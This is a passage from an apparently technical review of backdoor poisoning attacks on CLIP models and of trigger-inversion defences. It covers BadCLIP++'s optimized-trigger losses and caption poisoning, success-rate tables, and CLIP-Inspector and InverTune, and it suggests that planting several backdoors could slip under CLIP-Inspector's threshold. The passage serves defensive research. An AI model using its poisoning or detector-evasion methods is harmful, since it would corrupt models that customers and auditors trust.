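If we ignore the rescaling of $v$ to length one, the change in $v$ that lowers this loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_*-\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_j\,t_j\Big)$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the softmax gives to caption $j$. Each training step therefore pulls the image towards the banana caption and pushes it away from the captions that currently fit it best, such as one about a beach. The next poisoned image might show a wedding, and training pulls that one towards a banana caption as well. The poisoned pictures have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder can lower the loss on all of them only by responding to the trigger. The clean pairs keep ordinary beaches close to captions about beaches.

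In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for this change inside the image encoder. They tuned one model on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images poisoned with a small patch, both with an ordinary classification head instead of captions. They listed the five concepts that best described the output of each of four attention heads, units that combine information from different parts of the image. In the clean model, adding the patch changed at most one concept per head. In the backdoored model, it changed all five concepts for two heads, four for another and none for the remaining head. All four heads are in the last few layers, and the encoder has 384 heads in total, so these results give only a partial picture of where the backdoor is.

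Fixed prompts probably fail on new names because the encoder is frozen, and fine-tuning removes that restriction. The target's lead over class $k$ is still $f(A(x))\cdot(g_t-g_k)$, but training can now change $f$ until triggered images score higher with "banana" than with almost any other text. The backdoor would be most likely to fail on names whose text vectors are close to the target's, such as "plantain".

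Captions also give the attacker more varied competing texts than prompt tuning's fixed list of seen names, because each batch brings different captions. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 128 pairs, with 0.3% of all pairs poisoned, so a poisoned image usually had 127 ordinary captions competing with its own. If the paper's ten "iterations" were full passes through the data, the 1,500 poisoned images went through about 1.9 million such comparisons.

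### From Carlini and Terzis to the usual setting

Carlini and Terzis, who introduced this attack, poisoned CLIP's pre-training data. Bai and colleagues note that its success rate stayed below 80% with 1,500 poisoned samples in Conceptual Captions, a web dataset of about three million image-caption pairs.

Later studies mostly start from OpenAI's trained model and fine-tune it on poisoned data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on 500,000 pairs from the same dataset, 1,500 of them poisoned with "banana" as the target. They then classified ImageNet images by comparing them with the names of all 1,000 classes. The example from Carlini and Terzis used the same number of poisoned images, but here they make up six times the share of the data. The higher success rates may come from this larger share, from starting with a trained model, or both.

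CleanCLIP, which is mainly a defence, uses a poisoned model of this kind as its baseline. Bai and colleagues report an ASR of 94.60% and a clean accuracy of 58.40% for that model, compared with 98.75% and 67.10% for their own attack on a ResNet-50. The accuracies can't be compared fairly because prompt tuning, unlike fine-tuning on captions, uses labelled images of the classes.

### Success rates by trigger type

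Liang and colleagues compared their attack with 12 others. The next table shows the ASR, in percent, for seven of the 13 on ImageNet and three of its variants:

| Attack | Trigger | ImageNet | Sketch | V2 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Preset patch | 97.00 | 97.70 | 97.32 | 99.43 |
| Blended | Faint overlay on the whole image | 99.62 | 88.88 | 98.61 | 99.47 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 98.37 | 86.52 | 96.52 | 98.34 |
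| SIG | Faint stripes | 89.48 | 82.76 | 81.03 | 85.31 |
| SSBA | Hidden pattern, different for each image | 50.28 | 56.22 | 55.31 | 58.96 |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | Optimized patch | 98.81 | 99.31 | 98.97 | 99.75 |
| BadCLIP++ | Optimized patch that resembles a QR code | 99.99 | 99.90 | 99.99 | 99.99 |

Chance is 0.1% with 1,000 names, so even the weakest attack in the table did far better than chance. Two other attacks almost completely failed, with an ASR below 3%. The seven attacks shown reduced clean accuracy from 59.69% to between 58.4% and 58.9%, a loss that a customer could easily overlook.

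The preset triggers do better with fine-tuned encoders than with frozen ones. For example, WaNet's ASR on ImageNet's unseen classes was 90.02% in a CoCoOp model. An attacker who can change the encoder can train it to detect the warp, whereas a meta-network has only the traces of it that remain in CLIP's original features. SSBA may be weak because its pattern differs from image to image, so the encoder has less of a common signal to learn.

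On sketches, the three triggers that apply a preset change to the whole image lost between 7 and 12 points, while the patches lost almost nothing. A patch covers what is under it, so it looks the same on a drawing as on a photograph. A warp has little to distort on a mostly blank page, and an overlay may look different against plain white.

The ranking of the attacks changes again when the trigger is photographed with a camera. Liang and colleagues tested printed patches with real objects such as fruit and packaged goods. BadCLIP++ succeeded on 65.03% of the photographs, BadNets on 17.86% and dual-embedding BadCLIP on none. They attribute BadCLIP++'s success to its black-and-white pattern, which survives printing and blurring better than coloured patches. The optimized colours of the dual-embedding patch probably don't print accurately.

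### What the attacker optimizes

The two strongest attacks in the table are related. Liang published dual-embedding BadCLIP in 2024 with a partly different team, and BadCLIP++ is its successor. Both optimize the patch on a clean CLIP model before poisoning any data. BadCLIP++ does so on about 12,000 images, of which 1,900 show bananas and the rest are random, by minimising a weighted sum of three terms:

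$$0.1\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2\;+\;\max\big(\lVert \bar v-\bar v^{*}\rVert^2-\varepsilon,\,0\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_i,t_i^{*})$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of triggered image $i$, $\bar v$ is the average of these vectors, $\bar v^{*}$ is the average vector of real banana pictures, and $t_i^{*}$ is the vector of a banana caption. The first term draws the triggered images' vectors together, the second moves their average to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the real banana average, and the third aligns each image with the banana text. Fine-tuning therefore starts with a patch that already shifts image vectors toward the banana class.

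BadCLIP++ also changes the captions. A beach photograph with the caption "a photo of a banana" is an obvious mismatch, so the attacker inserts the banana phrase at a random place in the original caption. The effect on ASR supports the account of how the attack works:

| Attack | ASR on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 98.81% |
| Banana phrase mixed into the original caption | 63.22% |
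| Patch also moved towards real banana images | 84.30% |
| Triggered images also drawn together | 91.82% |
| Images to poison also chosen by their captions | 98.92% |
| Extra training losses added | 99.99% |

A mixed caption still describes the beach, so its vector lies between "beach" and "banana", and the poisoned image moves less towards the target. To compensate, the attacker chooses images whose mixed captions are, on average, closest to plain descriptions of bananas.

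The last step requires the attacker to control training. An attacker who can only supply data is limited to 98.92%, about the same as the older attack with obvious captions.

### How much of this is carry-over

The poisoned captions aren't organised by ImageNet class, so these studies don't divide the classes into seen and unseen ones. But 1,500 poisoned images can't cover 1,000 classes well. Suppose that each image belongs to one ImageNet class and that the attacker picks them at random, with every class equally likely. The expected share of classes without a single poisoned image is then

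$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1500}\approx 22\%$$

Real web images are much less evenly spread, so the share is probably higher. If it is at least 22%, we can calculate the lowest possible ASR on the classes without poisoned images. BadNets fails on 3% of all test images. Even if every failure came from these classes, its ASR there would be at least $1-0.03/0.223$, or about 87%. The same calculation gives 93% for WaNet and 98% for Blended.

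This bound is rough, since a web photograph can show several objects and a poisoned picture of one dog breed presumably helps the trigger work on other breeds. It also applies only to preset triggers. BadCLIP++ first optimizes its patch on 10,000 random images, which show many more kinds of object than the poisoned pairs alone.

The calculation concerns classes with no poisoned images, whereas the prompt-tuning studies also excluded clean images of their unseen classes. Here, the 498,500 clean pairs surely include pictures of many of the same classes, with captions that name them. It's hard to predict whether this helps or hurts the attack. Clean pictures of beaches with accurate captions might make a beach image with the trigger harder to misclassify, but they also keep the encoder working well on the kind of image the attacker wants misclassified.

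To test directly whether a backdoor carries over to unseen classes, a researcher would follow the usual protocol and split a dataset's classes in half. They would pair images from one half with captions such as "a photo of a wind farm", poison some of the pairs, and fine-tune both encoders on all the pairs with the contrastive loss. They would then classify triggered images from the other half by class name. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues ran this test.

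The result might be weaker than the figures for web captions. On EuroSAT, the target's caption would repeatedly compete with the same four others, and the encoder could learn a shift that beats only those four. Complete failure, as with fixed prompts, seems unlikely because training can move the image vector much further when the encoder isn't frozen. This experiment is more useful than one on a web crawl because it is closer to what a customer does when tuning CLIP on a small labelled dataset.

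### The claim that fine-tuning attacks don't generalise

Bai and colleagues, by contrast, say that BadEncoder doesn't generalise to unseen classes "due to the task-specific classifier". BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder on unlabelled images so that images containing the trigger get features like those of a picture of the target class. The victim then trains a linear classifier on top of the encoder.

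A linear classifier can't recognise a class it wasn't trained on, but a trigger can still work on images of that class. If the target is "truck", the classifier can label a triggered image of an unseen class as "truck", because "truck" is one of its outputs. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, and their paper reports no test of any fine-tuning attack on held-out classes.

The victim can also discard the linear classifier and go back to comparing images with text. Liang and colleagues tested BadEncoder this way, with "banana" as the target, and its ASR was 88.97% on ImageNet and 76.52% on sketches. So the backdoor in the encoder worked without a task-specific classifier. The CleanCLIP baseline that Bai and colleagues quote is another counterexample, with fine-tuned encoders and an ASR of 94.60%.

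Their experiments do reveal a different weakness in BadEncoder. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, they varied the unlabelled images available to the attacker:

| Unlabelled images | ASR on STL10 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 from STL10 | 99.96% |
| 5,000 from STL10 | 92.47% |
| 1,000 from STL10 | 17.39% |
| 5,000 from SVHN (house numbers) | 11.45% |

Chance is 10%, so the attack fails with 1,000 images, or with 5,000 of the wrong kind. An encoder trained with the trigger only on house numbers doesn't respond usefully to it on a photograph of a bird. Prompt-tuning BadCLIP reached 98.57% with 16 labelled images per class and no extra data. Bai and colleagues are therefore right that BadEncoder needs a lot of suitable data, but whether its backdoor works on new class names is a separate question.

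### When the victim trains a new classifier

An encoder-level backdoor can still depend on how the victim names the classes. Liang and colleagues froze each poisoned encoder and trained a new linear classifier on clean labelled images. ImageNet's list contains "banana". CIFAR-100's doesn't, so there they counted predictions of a related group of classes, presumably fruit and vegetables. The ASRs were:

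| Attack | ImageNet, text names | ImageNet, new linear classifier | CIFAR-100, new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.00% | 0.19% | 0.72% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 0.01% | 2.21% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% | 1.20% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% | 47.67% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% | 86.63% |

For the preset triggers, the backdoor almost disappears when only the vectors that represent the classes change. The encoder and the ImageNet classes are the same in both columns.

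A likely explanation is that poisoned captions move a triggered image towards the word "banana" without making it resemble a picture of a banana. When images are classified by comparing them with class names, the triggered image only needs to be more similar to "banana" than to the other names. A linear classifier learns from real pictures, so it may assign a triggered image that isn't near the real bananas to any class. The two optimized patches still work against a linear classifier because the attacker also moved triggered images towards real pictures of the target.

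This changes the meaning of the claim that fine-tuning backdoors don't generalise. Most of them fail with a new linear classifier, on old classes as well as new ones. But nearly all of them work when the classes are described in text, which is how people normally give CLIP new classes.

BadEncoder's 1.38% is hard to reconcile with its 99.96% on STL10, where the victim also trained a linear classifier. The two groups used different targets and datasets, and the 1.38% came from a dataset with a hundred times as many classes. The attack's ASR evidently depends heavily on such choices, so neither figure is a good guide to its ASR in other settings.

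The CIFAR-100 results show that a backdoor can redirect images even when its target isn't one of the classes, apparently by sending them to similar classes. Fruit and vegetables make up five of the 100 classes, so a clean classifier would pick one of them about 5% of the time, compared with 86.63% for BadCLIP++.

Equally high figures on two other datasets are weak evidence that the backdoor carries over. On OxfordPets, BadCLIP++ sent 72.91% of triggered images to a label related to its target, which seems to have been "dog". But 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs, so an accurate classifier would give about 68% of the images a dog label anyway. On SVHN, Liang and colleagues measured the share of triggered images that received the most common label, which was 76.85% for BadCLIP++ and 72.21% for VLTrojan, an attack that had almost no effect with text names. The patch may produce these figures simply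 by hiding part of the house number.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will tune. Liang and colleagues prepared the poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and trained a ViT-B/32 version on them. With a linear classifier, the attack success rate was 98.74% for BadCLIP++, 89.26% for dual-embedding BadCLIP and 0.05% for BadNets.

### When the trigger is an ordinary object

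Hu and colleagues' own attack doesn't alter any pixels. They choose a visual concept, such as water or an engine, and use an automatic tool to score how strongly each training image shows it. If $c(x)$ is the score of image $x$ and $\sigma$ a threshold, the poisoned set is

$$D^{(p)}=\{(x,\,y_{\text{target}}) : c(x)\geq\sigma\}$$

Hu and colleagues change only the images' labels. The threshold selects the top 1% of images, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The appendix gives a poisoning rate of 99%, which is probably the percentile of the threshold. They then tune the last nine layers of the image encoder together with a classification head.

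They report an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 for each of ten concepts, 93.5% to 96.4% on CIFAR-100, and 90.0% to 93.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The ASR was lower when they tuned only a few layers and approached 100% once they tuned more than six. The encoder therefore seems to matter, and the head can't learn the association well on its own.

Some of these results are not very surprising. The target class, "airplane", is also one of the trigger concepts. Relabelling pictures of airplanes as airplanes changes very little, and a clean model with 98% accuracy would already label nearly all of them that way. The other concepts are a poor match for CIFAR-10. It has no ovens, for instance, so the images with the highest "oven" score must show something else. The model may have learned to relabel whatever group of similar pictures the tool selected.

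An attacker can add the same patch to a picture of any class, so a patch trigger is independent of the class. An object trigger is part of the scene, so some classes contain it and others don't. Suppose the trigger is water, the target is "boat", and the held-out classes are "pier", "library" and "lake". Nearly every lake picture contains water, so the ASR for that class is almost the same as the model's error rate on ordinary lake pictures. Library pictures contain no water, so the trigger can't be tested on them. Only pier pictures, which appear both with and without much water, allow a comparison like the one for a patch.

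Even there, comparing against a clean model matters more than usual. Boats normally appear on water, so a model without a backdoor will also mistake some piers for boats, especially when the water is prominent.

Carry-over would also be visible in clean accuracy. If 40% of pier pictures show enough water to activate the backdoor, and it works every time, the model can't classify more than 60% of piers correctly. A customer who adds "pier" to the list would notice that CLIP is bad at piers, but probably wouldn't know why. With a patch trigger, the model can be accurate on every new class until someone adds the patch to an image.

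Hu and colleagues didn't hold out any classes, and their classification head has no outputs for new classes. To test carry-over, a researcher could caption pictures of water "boat", leave all pictures of piers out of the tuning data, and compare how a backdoored model and a clean model classify piers with and without water.

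## Finding the backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

A trigger that works on images of any class is useful to an attacker but also easier for a defender to find. An auditor can use trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that sends unrelated images to a single class, without having the attacker's trigger or training data. Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector to do this for CoCoOp models. With 1,000 unlabelled photographs, it classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

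### The search

The auditor in this scenario is a security firm that receives the tuned model from the customer. The firm can read the weights and compute gradients, and it has a list of possible target classes. The photographs come from Open Images, a large public collection, and show none of these classes.

For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a noise pattern $\delta$. Let $l_k(x)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and its prompt for class $k$. The search minimises a margin loss:

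$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad |\delta|\leq \frac{4}{255}\ \text{at every pixel}$$

The bracketed term is the lead of class $c$ over its strongest competitor. The loss is the negative of the average lead, so it is negative when $c$ is ahead on average. The limit on the noise is the same as in prompt-tuning BadCLIP.

The search for one class has five steps:

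1. Start with random noise within the limit.
2. Add the noise to 32 photographs, compute the loss and adjust the noise by gradient descent.
3. Cut back any pixel change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat with the next 32 photographs until all 1,000 have been through once, which takes about 32 adjustments.
5. Add the finished pattern to held-out photographs and record its ASR, along with the average loss during the search.

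The photographs need no labels because the desired answer is always $c$. They don't need to resemble the customer's images either, because the backdoor carries over. For prompt-tuning BadCLIP, reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.3% when the search used unrelated photographs and 98.6% when it used images from the customer's dataset. The largest difference was on UCF101, where the ASR was 83.7% with unrelated photographs and 99.0% with the customer's images.

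Jindal and colleagues also tried two simpler losses on four datasets. The margin loss gave an ASR of 91.09% for the true target, compared with 81.45% for cross-entropy and 77.66% for a loss that only raises the similarity with $c$. Patterns for the other classes had an average ASR of about 5% with all three losses, so even the weakest loss left a gap of 72 points between the target and the other classes.

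The search can succeed without recovering the attacker's trigger. On Caltech101, SIBA's sparse pattern worked on 63.52% of seen-class images, while the reconstructed noise worked on 92.69% of unrelated photographs. WaNet's trigger is a warp, which no fixed noise pattern can reproduce, but the reconstructed noise had an ASR of 73.33%. This is surprising, because *UNICORN* (2023) reports that searches for a small, static pixel pattern don't generalise to warps. One likely reason is that any noise works in CoCoOp if it makes the meta-network produce the malicious context.

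### Scoring the classes

A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector converts both to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a class is from the average of all candidates, and subtracts one from the other:

$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It then converts the values of $S$ to z-scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

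Suppose there are ten classes and "cat" is the target of a backdoor. Faint noise also happens to push some photographs towards "dog":

| Class | ASR | Average loss | $z_{\text{ASR}}$ | $z_{\text{loss}}$ | $S$ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90% | −8 | 2.87 | −2.88 | 5.75 | 2.88 |
| Dog | 30% | 2 | 0.54 | −0.52 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Each of the other eight | 5% | 6 | −0.43 | 0.42 | −0.85 | −0.43 |

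The final score for "cat" is above 2, so the auditor reports a backdoor with "cat" as its target.

Suppose instead that the model is clean, so "cat" has the same values as the other eight classes (5% and 6). "Dog" still has an ASR of only 30%, but its final score rises to 3.00, which is higher than the real backdoor's score. The score measures how much a class stands out from the others, not how well its trigger works.

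In practice there seems to be a further condition. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 in about two-thirds of models. But the highest scores of the ten clean models averaged 0.74, and only one model was flagged. Jindal and colleagues call a score invalid in one difficult case because the reconstructed trigger had an ASR below 50%. Their published algorithm doesn't include this minimum, but applying it throughout would explain the clean models' low scores.

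The score also has a ceiling. With $n$ classes, of which $m$ stand out equally and the rest are identical, each of the $m$ gets a final score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

With one target, the ceiling is 3 for ten classes and 7 for fifty. With three targets among ten classes, it is 1.53, which is below the threshold. An attacker could therefore try to evade detection by planting several backdoors in a model with few classes. Nobody appears to have tested this against CLIP-Inspector.

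### Results on 50 models

The test covered 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the backdoored models and one of the clean ones, so it classified 47 of the 50 correctly, an accuracy of 94%. It detected 95% of the backdoored models, though the paper's conclusion gives that share as 94%. High accuracy is also easier to reach on this test because calling every model backdoored would have scored 80%.

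The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.973. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, and this rate matters a lot if backdoors are rare. Suppose one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor, and the auditor catches 95% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Only about 9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

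The three errors were on the clean FGVCAircraft model, the DTD model with WaNet and the EuroSAT model with prompt-tuning BadCLIP. Jindal and colleagues attribute them to datasets whose classes CLIP has trouble telling apart. On EuroSAT, the search found a trigger for the true target with an ASR of 99.6%, so other classes must have looked suspicious too. A photograph of furniture matches none of EuroSAT's ten kinds of land, so no label scores far above the rest, and faint noise can probably change the predicted label to any of several classes.

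CLIP-Inspector named the right target class in 37 of the 38 models it flagged and flagged the other because of the wrong class. That model must have been EuroSAT with WaNet, because no other model fits the counts by both dataset and attack.

The auditor's list always included the true target, and a scan can't find a target whose name is not on the list. For datasets with more than 50 classes, the list contained 50 names, and scanning them took less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet names could take up to 20 hours.

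### Why searches for small triggers fail

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced class-by-class trigger search in *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that an attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, so in a backdoored model, sending every image to the target class should take a much smaller change than sending every image to any other class. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest effective trigger for each class and flags any class whose trigger is unusually small.

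It describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

As *BEAGLE* (2023) explains, a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between mix the original and replacement pixels. The search minimises the sum of the mask values while requiring the trigger to work. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues presented Pixel Backdoor, a method that drops the mask and directly minimises changes to individual pixels.

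Jindal and colleagues adapted both methods to CoCoOp and ran them on the same 50 models:

| | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.495 | 0.687 |
| True targets found, out of 40 | 37 | 4 | 24 |
| Other classes flagged by mistake | 3 | 140 | 55 |
| Time to scan 50 classes | Under 1 hour | 6 hours | 8 hours |

An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, so Neural Cleanse was no use at all.

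Faint noise across the whole image violates the assumption behind these methods because it changes all 50,176 pixels, the most a trigger can change. Neither method limits how strongly a pixel may change, and strongly altering a few thousand pixels can make CLIP assign an image to almost any class. On the clean Caltech101 model, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that sent 99.64% of photographs to the class used as the target in the attacks, compared with 7.51% for CLIP-Inspector's faint noise. When every class has a trigger that works, these methods can detect a backdoor only by the trigger's size, which is a poor guide if the real trigger isn't small.

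The mask formula could still describe faint noise. A mask value of about 0.03 at every pixel would reproduce changes of 4 levels on a mid-grey image, and these values add up to about 1,600. The mask that Neural Cleanse found for the BadCLIP target on Caltech101 added up to 3,836. The search may therefore have missed a solution with a smaller total, perhaps because penalising the mask drives most of its values to zero.

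Pixel Backdoor found the target in all ten Blended models but in only two of the WaNet models. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of CLIP-Inspector's noise limit from that of its score, because the older methods have neither. However, cross-entropy, a simpler loss, also separated the target clearly under the same noise limit, which suggests that the limit matters more than the score.

### The number of photographs

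With fewer photographs, the search finds weaker triggers. For prompt-tuning BadCLIP, the average ASR of the reconstructed trigger fell from 95.3% with 1,000 photographs to 89.2% with 500 and 60% with 100. Jindal and colleagues describe the drop from 1,000 to 100 photographs as 50 to 60%, but it is 35 points in their own figures. With 100 photographs, the ASR also varied widely between datasets, at 100% on ImageNet, 11% on DTD and 1% on UCF101.

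The ASR may fall with fewer photographs because the search makes fewer adjustments to the noise. The search goes through the photographs once in batches of 32, so 100 photographs would allow only four adjustments, and 500 would allow 16. In a separate test, Jindal and colleagues kept all 1,000 photographs but doubled the batch size, which also left 16 adjustments. The average ASR was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 photographs. An auditor with 100 photographs might therefore do much better by going through them ten times, unless the noise then fits those photographs too closely.

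### The variant that responds only to the exact trigger

The exact-trigger variant of prompt-tuning BadCLIP is meant to defeat this kind of search, because a near match to its trigger shouldn't work. The average ASR of the reconstructed triggers fell to 69.8%, but this was still higher than the 64.07% that the attacker's own trigger averaged on seen classes. On ImageNet, the reconstructed trigger reached 98.83% and the attacker's reached 71.68%. Random copies cover only a few of the patterns near the trigger, and gradient descent can evidently find others that the model never learned to ignore.

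Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector detected the variant on eight of ten datasets. It missed EuroSAT, where the score was 1.66. They also exclude UCF101 because the reconstructed trigger had an attack success rate of 30.96%, below their minimum of 50%. The rate on DTD was also below the minimum, at 31.54%, so the count should be seven with this rule and would be nine without it.

The scores in this test go up to 13.32, but a final score over 50 classes can't exceed 7, so they are probably values of $S$ before the second conversion. Applying that conversion wouldn't change the verdicts, because it divides $S$ by at most 2, and the lowest score apart from EuroSAT's was 6.32.

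### A small test on encoder-level backdoors

Nothing in the search requires a meta-network, so Jindal and colleagues also ran it on CLIP models whose image encoder they had poisoned by full fine-tuning. They used three blended patterns:

| Pattern | ASR, attacker's trigger | ASR, reconstructed trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.7% | 98.75% | 6.15 |
| Triangle | 86.1% | 96.88% | 5.93 |
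| Written text | 94.7% | 62.4% | 4.38 |

All three scores are well above 2. The paper reports that the method also separates clean models from poisoned ones here, but gives no score for a clean model. The test doesn't include an optimized patch such as dual-embedding BadCLIP's.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a different detector, which looks for triggers in the text given to CLIP. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 89%.

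CLIP-Inspector's performance on triggers that are ordinary objects is also unknown. Jindal and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated such attacks on CLIP, but Hu and colleagues' attack, which uses concepts such as water, is close to one.

### Repairing the model

The auditor can then use the reconstructed trigger to weaken the backdoor. Jindal and colleagues add the trigger to clean training images, keep the correct labels and tune the CoCoOp model on them for a small number of steps. Unlike detection, this requires labelled images from the customer's task.

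They compared this with three controls: tuning on clean images without any noise, on images with random noise, and on images with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong class. The table gives the ASR before and after each treatment, averaged over ten datasets:

| Attack | Before | Clean images | Random noise | Wrong-class trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-tuning BadCLIP | 99.0% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
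| Exact-trigger variant | 64.1% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 4.2% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 7.6% |
| WaNet | 92.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% |
| SIBA | 66.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| **Average** | 84.4% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 6.1% |

Average clean accuracy stayed at about 81%. An ASR of 6.1% is close to the 4% that random guessing would give on the seen label lists, so little of the backdoor seems to remain on these classes.

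Any further tuning removed the SIBA backdoor, so including SIBA makes the controls look more effective than they are. Without SIBA, the average ASR after tuning on clean images is 78.6%. Tuning on clean images also raised SIBA's clean accuracy by about three points. This is consistent with much of SIBA's ASR coming from a general bias toward the target class, which correctly labelled images would quickly undo.

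Jindal and colleagues report repair results only for seen classes. They describe the figures as the ASR on out-of-distribution images, but the starting ASR and accuracy match their seen-class averages almost exactly.

The repair might not carry over to the unseen classes. It could train the meta-network to ignore the noise, which would disable the backdoor for every class name. But it could also adjust the malicious context just enough for the seen names to score higher than the target, and the target might still outscore new names. The WaNet result favours the first possibility. Tuning on additive noise also disabled a warping trigger, so the repair must have changed something that the two triggers share. Testing the repaired models on the unseen classes would show whether the repair carries over, without further training.

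### InverTune

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to backdoors in CLIP's encoders. The defender has the suspect model but not the poisoned data, and doesn't know the target. The defender also needs 50,000 clean images and a list of possible class names. The paper takes the images from ImageNet and uses ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the list.

InverTune first identifies the target with a single search. It computes one noise pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without specifying which wrong class they should go to. If the model has a backdoor, the easiest wrong answer is usually the target. The defender picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

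$$\hat t=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{noise}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In the main tests, the target was "mushroom", and the method identified it in all six attacks, though sometimes narrowly. The share of "mushroom" rose by 97 points for dual-embedding BadCLIP but only 4 points for BadEncoder, where the class with the next-largest rise gained 0.6 points. For WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 25.99.

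The second step reconstructs a trigger for that class, using a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse. It minimises

$$5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term moves the image vector towards the target's text and away from the other class names. The second keeps the vector from moving too far, the third keeps the picture looking similar, and the last keeps the mask small. The weight on the mask turns out to be critical. This is the ASR of the reconstructed trigger at four different weights:

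| Weight on mask size | BadNets (patch) | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 81.70% | 93.97% | 80.10% | 92.38% |
| 0.01 | 83.73% | 90.21% | 76.38% | 90.81% |
| 0.05 | 48.75% | 20.02% | 12.44% | 30.06% |
| 0.1 | 43.32% | 10.02% | 0.05% | 20.03% |

A strong preference for small masks makes the search worse for all four triggers, but much more so for the three that cover the whole image. This is direct evidence that Neural Cleanse fails on such triggers because it prefers small masks.

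In the third step, InverTune compares the image encoder's activations on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers and then the neurons whose activations differ most, and tunes only those neurons for 200 steps on one batch of 64 images. One loss trains them to activate the same way with and without the trigger, and a second loss preserves the similarity between clean images and their texts.

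| Attack | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | COCO retrieval, before | COCO retrieval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73% | 0.02% | 95.88% | 0.04% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 0.14% | 99.76% | 0.52% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 0.28% | 97.42% | 1.12% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 0.09% | 99.60% | 0.48% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 1.02% | 98.13% | 1.73% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 98.36% | 0.49% | 99.28% | 0.68% |

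The average reduction on ImageNet is 89.88 points. The 97.87% in the abstract is for dual-embedding BadCLIP alone. Average clean accuracy fell from 57.6% to 55.0%, but it fell by seven points with ViT-B/16, the encoder used in the prompt-tuning studies.

The retrieval results come closest to testing whether a repair carries over to new text. The captions come from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and the attack succeeds if a caption related to the target ranks in the top ten. InverTune used ImageNet's class names rather than these captions to find and reconstruct the trigger, and the attack still almost disappeared. However, both tests used the same target.

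Naming the right class matters as much here as in CLIP-Inspector's repair. When Sun and colleagues deliberately used "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the remaining ASR was only 0.97%, but it was 49.38% with "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, and 78.88% with "bee". They argue that a target missing from the 1,000 names usually has a close relative among them. That may be true of common objects, but an attacker who poisons captions can choose any phrase as the target, including a brand or a person's name.

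InverTune couldn't identify the target when only about 50 of 500,000 images were poisoned, but that attack had a success rate of just 1.30%. On a clean model, InverTune's first step picked a different class on each run, and the triggers reconstructed for two of these classes worked on less than 0.2% of images. An auditor could probably use this difference to tell backdoored models from clean ones, although Sun and colleagues don't set a threshold or measure false alarms.

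InverTune's first step might also reveal a backdoor in a CoCoOp model, since it only requires checking which class the noise pushes predictions towards. The third step would have to tune the meta-network instead of the image encoder.

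## Removing the backdoor by further training

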